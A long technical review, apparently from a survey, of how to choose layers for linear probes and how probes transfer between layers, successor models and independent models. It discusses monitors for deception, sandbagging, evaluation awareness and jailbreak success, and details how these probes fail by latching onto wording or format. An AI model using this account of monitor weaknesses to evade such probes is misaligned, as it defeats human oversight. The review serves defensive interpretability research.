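On this dataset, the choice of layer hardly matters past 30% depth. AUROC stays above 0.996 at those depths in every model, so using any of these layers chosen on another task lowers AUROC by at most 0.004.

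The choice of layer may matter much more on other prompts. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm, and tested probes trained only on plain answers. In the 27B model, the probe at layer 27 averaged an AUROC of 0.485. In a later experiment with the same styles, a probe at layer 34 averaged 0.918, and Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer. If so, two layers that performed almost equally well on plain answers differ by more than 0.4 on styled ones. However, the 4B model's average also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to 0.910, and Kumar reports no change of layer there, so something else probably changed as well.

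### When a probe fails on a new task, is the layer to blame?

Kumar's probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar used the factual questions, roleplay scenarios that call for deception, and examples from MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts what it appears to believe. On average, probes trained on one of these datasets performed close to chance on the others.

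This failure has two possible causes. The probe may read a layer that suits one kind of deception and not another, or it may have learned a direction that does not separate honest from deceptive answers in the new dataset. Kumar separated these causes in the 12B and 27B models by testing each source probe on a target dataset in three ways:

1. The probe stays at the best layer for the source dataset.
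2. Its weights move unchanged to the best layer for the target dataset.
3. A new probe trains on the source dataset at the best layer for the target dataset.

The table gives the average AUROC on the target datasets, calculated where necessary from the differences that Kumar reports.

| Probe | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Source probe at its own layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| Same weights at the target's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
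| Retrained on source data at the target's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |
| Trained on target data | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Moving the weights did worst, because a direction learned at one layer may not have the same meaning at another. The retrained probe doesn't have this problem, but its AUROC was still 0.048 lower than the original probe's in the 12B model and 0.028 lower in the 27B model, leaving gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 to a probe trained on the target data. Most of what the probes learned from one kind of deception therefore did not apply to another, and this was a bigger obstacle than the layer.

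Kumar presents the first row as a repeat of the study's full transfer results, but the six scores in those results average 0.575 for the 12B model and 0.418 for the 27B model. If these lower averages are right, retraining at the target's best layer raised AUROC by 0.088 and 0.156, closing 21% and 27% of the gap. The layer would then matter somewhat, but the training data would still account for most of the failure.

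The test also covered only one alternative layer per target. Probes trained on the target data are probably almost perfect at many layers, as they are for the factual questions, so the choice of the top-scoring layer may be nearly arbitrary. That layer need not be the best one for a probe trained on other data. Scoring the source-trained probes from every layer on the target data would show whether probes from any layer transfer well.

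The study has one author, covers one model family, and relies on prompts to produce deception. The prompts are a particular concern because the probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. When Kumar told a model to give a false answer, the answer still contained the correct one 29% to 41% of the time. The probes scored these failed lies as high as the successful ones, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both groups in the 4B and 27B models. Kumar identified failed lies by searching for the exact expected answer, so the groups are imperfect. For example, an answer that named World War II counted as a successful lie because the expected answer was "WWII".

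If the probes mainly detect the instruction, this could also explain the flat curves, because attention can copy information about the instruction to the last token from the first layer onwards.

Results from another model also suggest that the training data matters more than the layer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B for all their probes. A probe trained on roleplay scenarios had an AUROC of 0.606 to 0.874 on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on the target data reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was linearly accessible at that layer and the roleplay probe had learned the wrong direction.

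Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from the target dataset to select a few principal components of the activations, and limited the roleplay probe to those. This raised its AUROC on one of the insider-trading datasets from 0.706 to 0.929, although its weights were still fitted only to roleplay data. They took layer 15 from another study, where it had transferred best between domains, so other layers might have done worse.

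### Cases where the choice carried over

A layer chosen on one dataset can work well on another when the task stays the same. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose a layer for each of three models in *TRACE*, a system that detects and reduces harmful output as a model writes it. They trained a probe at each candidate layer to classify replies from the WildGuard dataset as harmful or safe, reading the last token of each reply. They then used the layer with the highest cross-validated accuracy for both WildGuard and a second dataset, S-Eval. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on each dataset at that layer.

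| Model | Chosen layer | Accuracy on WildGuard | Accuracy on S-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| InternLM3-8B | 34 | 86.2% | 91.2% |

Comparing the chosen layer with the best layer for S-Eval is more informative than looking at its accuracy alone, which may be high simply because S-Eval is easier. Garg and colleagues repeated the sweeps for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds and a higher limit on reply length. On both datasets, the chosen layer came within 0.25 percentage points of the best one, which is less than the typical variation between cross-validation folds.

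This is good evidence that a layer chosen on one dataset can also suit another with the same kind of label. Both datasets label whether a reply is harmful, so the result is not evidence about different tasks.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose a different layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each of three tasks. They chose layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations (where mistakes could do serious harm) and layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The cross-validated AUROCs were 1.000, 0.949 and 0.940 respectively. They suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to detect at later layers.

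The difference between layers 12 and 20 matters little for deception, where AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer when layers tied, and using layer 19 or 20 instead would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. Choosing a layer on deception and using it for a harder task is riskier, because near-perfect results at ten layers give little guidance about which of them suits the harder task. Complexity is also not the only possible reason for the later layer, because the training data differed. The probes averaged over about 58 tokens per example for high-stakes situations and only six for deception.

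A near-perfect score during selection does not reliably predict performance on new data either. The best of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but none exceeded 0.706 on roleplay scenarios. One of the other layers between 11 and 20 might have done better on roleplay, but no one could have identified it from the selection data.

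### Best depth and model size

Researchers who reuse a layer in a larger model usually convert it to a relative depth. Bajwa and Poesio's comparisons with earlier studies suggest that this may select a layer that is too late. For deception, they chose a layer at 38% depth, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used one at 28% in Llama-3.3-70B. For high-stakes situations, they chose one at 63%, while McKenzie and colleagues had used one at 39% in a 70-billion-parameter model. In both comparisons, the layer used in the larger model was relatively earlier, but the studies selected their layers in different ways.

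In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied a single method to 11 models. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Manek used differences between average activations to detect evaluation awareness. The test set contains 200 evaluation and 200 deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

| Model | Best relative depth | AUROC at that depth |
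|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.694 |

Manek concludes that the best depth moves from late to early layers as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models get larger. Manek cautiously suggests that this shift may happen because larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. The two small Llama 3.2 models don't show this pattern.

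The result for Qwen 2.5 14B does not fit that explanation. This model has 48 layers, and Manek reads the input to each layer, so on Manek's definitions a depth of 2% is the input to the first layer. No attention has taken place by then, so the probe gives each token a fixed score. It averages these scores, so its output depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, not on their order or context.

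The direction is also hard to interpret before the first layer. Manek computes it from the activation at an answer token such as "A" or "B", and at that stage a given token has the same vector in every prompt. The difference between the two groups' averages can therefore only reflect how often each answer token occurred in each group. If this direction separates the test prompts, the most likely reason is a difference in their wording or format. The 32B model peaked after a single layer, which gives it only slightly more opportunity to form an abstract representation.

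Manek gives no uncertainty for the peaks. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024, so small differences between layers could be chance. The peak in Gemma 2 27B is particularly doubtful. Even if none of its 46 layers held any signal, the highest of 46 independent measurements would average about 0.56, not far below the 0.586 Manek found.

Manek treats deployment as the positive class, but the direction appears to point from deployment to evaluation. If it does, a high AUROC means that the probe ranks the test prompts in the opposite order to its training examples. Manek warns against interpreting the sign of the scores. But if Manek took the highest AUROC, a layer where the direction worked as intended would have scored below 0.5 and could not have been the peak.

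Kumar's results for deception show no steady trend with model size either. The median best depths in the four Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, were 50%, 18%, 65% and 42%. These studies don't support a general rule for using the best layer in a small model to choose one in a large model.

### When wording or format decides the peak

The clearest case of a sweep that selected for wording is in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026), which studied models that turn written instructions into robot actions. The study took five ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and added either a harmless reason or a harmful one. Some harmful reasons only implied the harm, while others stated it bluntly, such as wanting to burn a cat's paws. Karne and Balaji trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless instructions on four of the tasks, tested it on the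 remaining one, and repeated this for every task.

When the search covered all layers, it selected layer 0, the initial token vectors, in four of the five rounds for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the robot models. For both robot models, AUROC at the input end was between 0.96 and 1.00, about the same as for a classifier that only counts words.

Karne and Balaji then excluded the first quarter of the layers, a limit they fixed before seeing the new results. For OpenVLA-OFT, AUROC fell to about 0.73 for implied harm and 0.86 for blunt harm. Since the excluded layers scored higher, excluding them was a decision about what the probe should detect, not a correction for measurement error. A probe on layer 0 could be the better monitor if future harmful instructions use the same words, but it would probably fail on new wording. The exclusion is only a partial solution, because the residual stream can carry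 information about individual words to later layers.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the selected layer also depended on which task Karne and Balaji left out. The five rounds selected layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21, even though any two rounds shared three of their four training tasks. In Llama-2-7B, the language model that OpenVLA-OFT derives from, all five rounds selected layer 14. Repeating the selection with a different task left out each time is therefore a useful check of whether the choice is stable in a given model.

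In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether changing the layer can remove a confound in the training data for evaluation-awareness probes. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions, labelled as evaluation, from ordinary user messages, labelled as deployment. The two groups had similar lengths but different formats. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The rewritten messages still counted as deployment.

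A second set of probes was trained on all four combinations of purpose and format. Their training data included both the rewritten messages and conversational prompts that counted as evaluation. The table shows how many of the rewritten deployment messages each kind of probe labelled as evaluation.

| Layer | Trained on benchmarks and ordinary messages | Trained on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
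| 8 | 94.3% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 94.3% | 4.8% |
| 24 | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 7.2% |
| 31 | 94.6% | 6.0% |

The ordinary probes had learned the format, and they failed equally at every layer in the table. Rewriting the messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probes were responding to layout rather than style. Changing the training data reduced the error from about 94% to between 5% and 7%. A layer sweep would not have revealed the problem, because probes at every layer solved the original training task almost perfectly.

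It is less certain that the second set of probes learned what an evaluation is. The conversational evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, MuTual, and the rewritten messages all came from one model, so the probes could have learned to recognise the four sources. When Devbunova tested the layer 24 probe on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, it labelled them all as deployment, which suggests that it had not learned a general concept of evaluation.

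### A layer for detection and a layer for steering

A good layer for detecting a behaviour may be a poor place to steer it. Bajwa and Poesio selected the two separately. To find where steering worked, they showed the model a transcript in which the behaviour was absent, added a direction to the activations of the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect of steering is

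effect = (D_steered − D_absent) / (D_present − D_absent)

D_absent is the average for unsteered transcripts without the behaviour, and D_present is the average for those with it. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model judged the steered transcripts as it judged real examples of the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio then chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

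| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The measurement method may favour early layers. Bajwa and Poesio changed activations only at the transcript's tokens, but the model's answer comes from the last token of the prompt. If attention has already copied the relevant information to that last token by layer 15, changing the transcript's activations at layer 20 is too late to affect the answer.

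This measure also reflects how the model judges a transcript, not how it behaves. Steering mostly had little effect on a judge model's ratings of the behaviour in the model's own replies. In one set of new deception scenarios, the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Sycophancy changed most, with its average rating rising from about 1 to more than 9, but the replies also became much less coherent. The early layers in the table are therefore not necessarily the best for changing behaviour.

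In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found the opposite order for factual answers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering could change an answer from London to Paris at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer. Yet a small trained neural network could recover some answers from much earlier layers, with 91% accuracy at layer 5 for sequences such as the days of the week.

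Billa found that steering worked best where the model's unembedding, applied to an intermediate activation, already ranked the correct token first. In Gemma-2-2B, this never happened before layer 16 and became common only between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, the accuracy of this early readout correlated with the effect of steering at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the kind of question. Part of this correlation arises because both rise with depth, and after controlling for depth, the correlation for all questions combined was 0.51.

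The two studies can both be right because they measured different effects. Billa measured the probability of a single token, and a direction added near the output can raise that token's logit directly. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for a similar reason. An intervention meant to change how a model judges a transcript has to happen earlier, because it depends on processing in later layers. Researchers should therefore choose a steering layer using an experiment that measures the effect they want.

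### How to choose a layer

For a probe that only has to detect something, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Split the labelled prompts into training, selection and test sets. Keep different versions of the same prompt in the same set.
2. If possible, take the selection set from a different source than the training set, and make it hard enough that the layers don't all score close to 1.0.
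3. Compare each layer with a classifier that sees only the text. If a probe on the initial token vectors does as well as any later layer, wording may explain the result.
4. Resample the selection prompts many times, and compute how far each layer is from the best one in each sample.
5. Keep every layer whose gap to the best one is no larger than its standard error, and choose among them on other grounds, such as speed.
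6. Report the chosen layer's score on the test set, along with the range of layers that did about as well.

The invented results below show how the fifth step works.

| Layer | AUROC on the selection set | Gap to the best layer | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.941 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.950 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.953 | 0 | – |
| 24 | 0.951 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 28 | 0.938 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

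Layers 16, 20 and 24 are reasonable choices. Layer 16 gives the fastest monitor, while layer 20 leaves a margin on both sides in case the curve shifts on new prompts. The gap at layer 12 is three times its standard error, so the evidence against that layer is fairly strong.

The gap in AUROC between layers 12 and 20 can have a much smaller standard error than either AUROC alone, because both are measured on the same prompts. Comparing two separate confidence intervals ignores this and could make layer 12 look as good as layer 20.

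When there are too few labels for a separate selection set, a fixed choice such as Odonnat and colleagues' site at 60% depth is a sensible default. It may not be the best layer, but its test score will not be inflated by a search over layers.

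## Applying a probe trained at one layer to another layer

A probe trained at one layer can be applied at any other layer of the same model, because the residual stream has the same width throughout, but it may not work there. Kumar's deception probes got worse when applied unchanged to another layer, while a probe for a model's preferences worked almost equally well across the second half of Gemma 3 27B. How well a probe transfers depends on what the layers in between add to the residual stream.

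### How the score changes between layers

Take a probe with weights w and offset b, trained at layer i. The activation at a later layer j is the activation at layer i plus every update from the layers in between:

h(j) = h(i) + U, where U = Σ [a(k) + m(k)] for k = i+1, …, j

The probe's score at layer j is therefore

w·h(j) + b = w·h(i) + b + w·U

so moving the probe changes each score by exactly w·U. Suppose a refusal probe gives every refused prompt +2 and every answered prompt −2 at layer i, with equally many prompts of each kind. The table shows how different values of w·U affect it.

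| w·U | Score, refused | Score, answered | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for all prompts | +2 | −2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| +3 for all prompts | +5 | +1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| +1 if refused, −1 if answered | +3 | −3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| −3 if refused, +3 if answered | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0% |

If every prompt's score shifts by +3, the probe predicts a refusal for all of them but still ranks them perfectly, so raising the threshold from 0 to +3 restores full accuracy. An update that depends on the class can strengthen the signal or reverse it. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversal unless the user also flips the probe's sign.

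If the updates pointed in random directions, they would change the component along w very little. In 4,096 dimensions, with w of length 1, an update of length 64 would typically change it by only about 1. Real updates are not random, so the change can be much larger.

Updates also vary between prompts of the same class. Suppose the two classes' scores at layer i are normally distributed around +2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If w·U adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3, each class's standard deviation rises to √10, or about 3.2, and AUROC falls to 0.81. Unlike the moved probe, a probe retrained at layer j could give less weight to the directions with this extra variation.

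### Longer activations and standardisation

Residual stream activations usually get longer with depth, so an offset b fitted at one layer can be wrong for the values of w·h at another. Suppose w·h is 5 for refused prompts and 1 for answered ones, and b is −3, so the scores are +2 and −2. If every activation is four times as long at a later layer, the scores become 17 and 1, and the probe predicts a refusal for every prompt, although the ranking of the prompts doesn't change.

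Rescaling the activations can cause the opposite error. Hollinsworth and colleagues divide each layer's activations by a constant, their root-mean-square length over 512 training examples. If the activations double in length by growing only in directions perpendicular to w, w·h stays at 5 and 1. Dividing by the new layer's constant then halves these values to 2.5 and 0.5, so the scores become −0.5 and −2.5 and the probe never predicts a refusal. Keeping the old layer's constant avoids this. Dividing each activation by its own length is riskier because it can also change how the probe ranks the examples.

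Many probes standardise every coordinate with the means and standard deviations of their training data. Recomputing the means at layer j removes a shared shift without any labels, provided the new prompts contain about the same proportion of refusals as the training data. But recomputing the standard deviations changes the probe's direction. If the probe has weights (1, 1), and the standard deviations go from (1, 1) to (1, 4), the second coordinate counts a quarter as much as before. It is therefore worth testing the old standard deviations with the new means before replacing both.

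### Accuracy matrices for jailbreak probes

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) made the earlier of two direct measurements in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request, in five open chat models. They trained a probe at each layer to predict from the last prompt token whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested it at the other layers. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

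Probes worked well at layers near the one they were trained on, and accuracy declined smoothly with distance. They also transferred better to deeper layers than to earlier ones. This may be partly because deeper layers were slightly easier to probe. Another possible reason is that each layer adds its update to the residual stream. A signal at layer i therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, but a probe trained at a later layer j may rely on updates that the model has not yet made at layer i.

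In the invented example below, the first coordinate records refusal at both layers. The second records only the topic at layer i, but between layers i and j the model adds 3 to it for refused prompts and subtracts 3 for answered ones. Each probe's weights are proportional to the difference between the class averages at its layer, which gives (1, 0) at layer i and (1, 3) at layer j.

| Prompt | Layer i | Layer j | Layer i probe at layer j | Layer j probe at layer i |
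|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, topic A | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 |
| Refused, topic B | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| Answered, topic A | (−1, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 2 |
| Answered, topic B | (−1, −1) | (−1, −4) | −1 | −4 |

The probe trained at layer i still separates the classes perfectly at layer j. When the probe trained at layer j is applied at layer i, it mostly detects the topic, and its AUROC falls to 0.75.

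Kirch and colleagues measured accuracy, which can fall to 50% when a change of layer shifts all the probe's scores by the same amount, even though the ranking of examples stays the same. Some of the drop in accuracy between distant layers may therefore come from badly placed thresholds, and computing AUROC for each pair of training and test layers would show how much.

In the same study, small neural networks transferred better between layers than linear probes did. The study counted transfers with more than 80% accuracy, and that count partly depends on how accurate a probe is at its own layer. This may also explain some of the weaker transfer in Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where jailbreak success was harder to predict in the first place.

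### Early and late blocks in a preference probe

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between two tasks. They then gave each task a utility, a number fitted to best explain the choices, and used a linear probe to predict it from the model's activations at the token that ends the user's turn. They scored the probe by the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Like AUROC, the correlation doesn't change if every prediction is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number.

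One study trained probes to predict utilities at 20 layers spread through a 62-layer model. The correlation between predicted and actual utilities was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and then declined slowly. The probes' weight vectors formed two groups. Those from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbours. Those from layers 2 to 17 formed a looser group that was nearly perpendicular to the late one. A probe from the late group predicted utilities almost as well at other late layers as at its own, but transfer between the early and late groups was poor in both directions.

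The late probes were nearly interchangeable even though a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. That cosine is still far from chance, since two random directions in this model's 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 1.73) also have a cosine of 0.5, but they give almost the same scores if the second coordinate hardly varies between prompts. Testing a moved probe is therefore more informative than comparing its weights with those of a probe trained at the new layer.

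Gilg and colleagues conclude that the model has a single preference axis that is stable across most of the network. The late block supports this for about half of the layers, but the early block does not. In early layers, the probes may be detecting features that predict a task's appeal, such as its topic, instead of the model's own evaluation.

Another of their experiments suggests why the late block is stable. They wrote two prompts that presented the same two tasks in opposite orders, then copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one prompt to the other. At layers 28 to 34, this reversed more than half of the model's choices. At layer 35 it reversed almost none, although the preference remained readable for many more layers. By then, later computation no longer seems to depend on the signal at this token, and the residual stream may just carry it forward. A moved probe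 then works well because w·U has little to do with the utility.

A preference direction from one layer could also steer the model at another. In tests with several personas, Gilg and colleagues took the direction from layer 32 and applied it at layer 23, adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. On average, the model chose the favoured task about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% when they reversed the signs.

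Both studies used behaviour probes, so the blocks of layers may be different for concept probes. There is seldom a reason to move a probe between layers of one model, because the same labelled prompts can train a new probe at the other layer. Transfer matters more when the original data are no longer available, or when a design such as Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate applies the same classifier weights to every layer.

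### Learned translation: the logit lens and the tuned lens

When two layers represent the same information in different directions, a learned map may translate between them. The best-known example grew out of the logit lens, a method without a learned map that the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, so it uses a final-layer readout at an earlier layer. *QLENS* (2025) describes this as setting all later updates to zero.

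*QLENS* describes two weaknesses of the logit lens. The lens can consistently give some tokens more probability than the model's real output does, which resembles the shared shift in the refusal example. Intermediate layers may also represent information in different directions from the last layer, and the same problem arises when a probe's weights are moved to another layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

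That result comes from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), in which Belrose and colleagues introduced a learned correction. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a matrix A and a vector c and replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + Ah + c

before applying the final normalisation and unembedding. The vector c can correct a shared shift, and A can rotate or rescale the activations. Both usually start at zero, which makes the untrained lens identical to the logit lens. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts A and c so that the predictions match the model's final next-token probabilities. It needs ordinary text but no labels.

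The same map can carry a probe from the last layer to an earlier one. If the probe reads the final activation before normalisation, its score on a translated activation is

w·(h + Ah + c) + b = (w + Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

which is another linear probe on h. With enough labels, a probe trained directly at the earlier layer should do at least as well. Translation is most useful when a final-layer probe exists but its labelled data do not.

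For a width of 4,096, the map (A and c) has about 16.8 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for the probe. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), which proposes a successor called OmniLens, calculates that separate maps for every component of every layer would approach half the size of the language model. Two other recent papers keep the original design. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains the maps on Indian languages, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) trains each set of maps on about 66 million tokens and uses them to compare the intermediate predictions of models with different architectures.

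A tuned lens learns to reproduce next-token probabilities, so it may discard information that a probe needs but that rarely affects the next token. It is also unreliable for finding the layer at which the model makes a decision, because it can make a property appear earlier than the model computes it. If an early layer contains clues that usually lead to a refusal, the lens's learned map can turn those clues into refusal words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the map can hide intermediate computation in this way.

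*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a simpler map on function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a particular task. The map could rescale each coordinate but could not rotate the activations. It made the readout slightly worse in four of six models, and even the largest improvement was small. This does not show, as the paper concludes, that the vectors do not encode the answer in rotated coordinates, because a map that cannot rotate would be expected to fail even if they did. Repeating the test with a full matrix, which can rotate the activations, would be more informative.

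### Translating between models

Similar maps can connect two different models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained maps in both directions between the activations of a small model and a larger one. They then converted Pythia-160M's activations into Pythia-70M's and applied probes trained on Pythia-70M. Across eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M.

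A map between models can evidently preserve the information some probes need while losing much else. When computation started in the smaller Pythia model and finished in the larger one, the next-token loss was 27% higher than the larger model's own. Steering directions for the language of a reply, transferred between two Gemma 2 models, worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

Layers at the same relative depth in two models do not always correspond. Chen and colleagues chose a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations correlated with it most strongly. For Pythia, a layer halfway through the smaller model matched one a third of the way through the larger. For the two Gemma 2 models, the matched layers were at almost equal depths, 77% and 79%.

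### From a base model to its successors

A map may be unnecessary when one model is derived from another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, at the same layer and with the base model's standardisation. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by finetuning the base model on text from its stronger model R1.

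The training data came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words. To measure how the representation changed, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one in both models. The two directions differed by 17° to 35° across the eight successors, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A simple calculation shows why such a rotation need not do much damage. If the two classes form equally large, round Gaussian clouds, the distance d between their average scores, measured in standard deviations, is related to AUROC by

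AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Rotating the direction by an angle θ reduces d to d·cos θ. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.93, a rotation of 30° keeps 87% of d and lowers AUROC to 0.90. The next table compares this prediction with the results for the distilled models.

| Base model | Rotation | AUROC, base probe on distilled model | AUROC, probe trained on distilled model | Share of d predicted | Share of d kept |
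|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 86% | 95% |

In all four cases, the probes kept more of the separation than the angle predicts. As with the preference probes, some of the rotation is probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The rotation was not specific to harm, since directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts.

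The thresholds transferred less well. On the base models, the probes falsely flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from another dataset, and on the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68%. Yet AUROC for separating these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042. This pattern would occur if the scores of both kinds of request shifted together. A probe can therefore transfer well by AUROC and still need a new threshold.

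Some of the transfer may reflect the wording of the prompts, which is the same for every model. The base-model probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 on the other dataset in Llama-3.1-8B. These are also concept probes, and Tsatsos did not measure whether the models refused. Finetuning often changes what a model refuses, so a refusal probe could transfer less well.

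### Independently trained models

Successors inherit their coordinates from the base model, but independently trained models need not use the same ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) solves this by describing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors, so the first coordinate in both is the angle to the first anchor.

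Suppose a prompt has the activation (1, 0) in one model, and two anchors have the activations (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are 45° and 90°. If another model has the same activations rotated by a quarter turn, the prompt becomes (0, 1) and the anchors become (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). An ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) gives the prompt a score of 0 instead of 1, but the angles are still 45° and 90°. A probe trained on the angles therefore works in both models.

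Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are good models for testing transfer because each has 32 layers of width 4,096, so an ordinary probe trained at one layer can be applied to another without adjustment. Bakker and Louizos used multiple-choice questions and trained probes to predict either the option a model would choose or the correct option. The table gives mean AUROCs on a 100-point scale, calculated partly from the study's individual results.

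| Probe moved between the two models | Model's choice | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, one layer | 51.7 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| Probe on angles to 300 anchors, all layers | 99.3 | 88.7 | 94.0 |

Equal width is not enough for a probe to transfer between the two models. Both models represent similar relations between these questions, but their individual coordinates do not match.

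The rise from 48.0 to 94.0 may not be due to the anchors alone, however, because the ordinary probe read one layer, at 80% depth, while the anchored probe read all layers. The anchors probably account for most of the gain, because in tests across more models, anchored probes on all layers had no consistent advantage over anchored probes on one layer. Testing an anchored probe on only layer 25 of Llama and Mistral would show whether this holds for this pair.

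Probes can fail to transfer even when the geometry is similar. Anchored probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct reached an AUROC of only 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 78.5. The information was linearly accessible in GPT-OSS-20B, but the other models' probes did not detect it. Identifying such failures still requires labelled data from the target model.

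These experiments provide little evidence about which depths correspond. Tsatsos compared identical layers, and the single-layer probes of Bakker and Louizos always used the same relative depth in both models. Using all layers avoids having to choose a depth, but the layers may not count equally. Bakker and Louizos joined the layers' activations without rescaling them, so if one layer's activation vectors are ten times as long as another's, they contribute about 100 times as much to the dot products that determine the angles. The combined representation may therefore mostly reflect the layers with the longest activation vectors.

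Anchors could also be used to test transfer between layers of the same model. A probe trained on angles to the anchors at layer 10 would be applied to angles to the same anchors at layer 40. If this worked where reusing an ordinary probe's weights had failed, the two layers would arrange the prompts similarly but in different coordinates. If it also failed, the layers might differ by more than a rotation. A large shared shift could also cause the failure, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles between them. Subtracting each layer's average activation before computing the angles would remove that shift.
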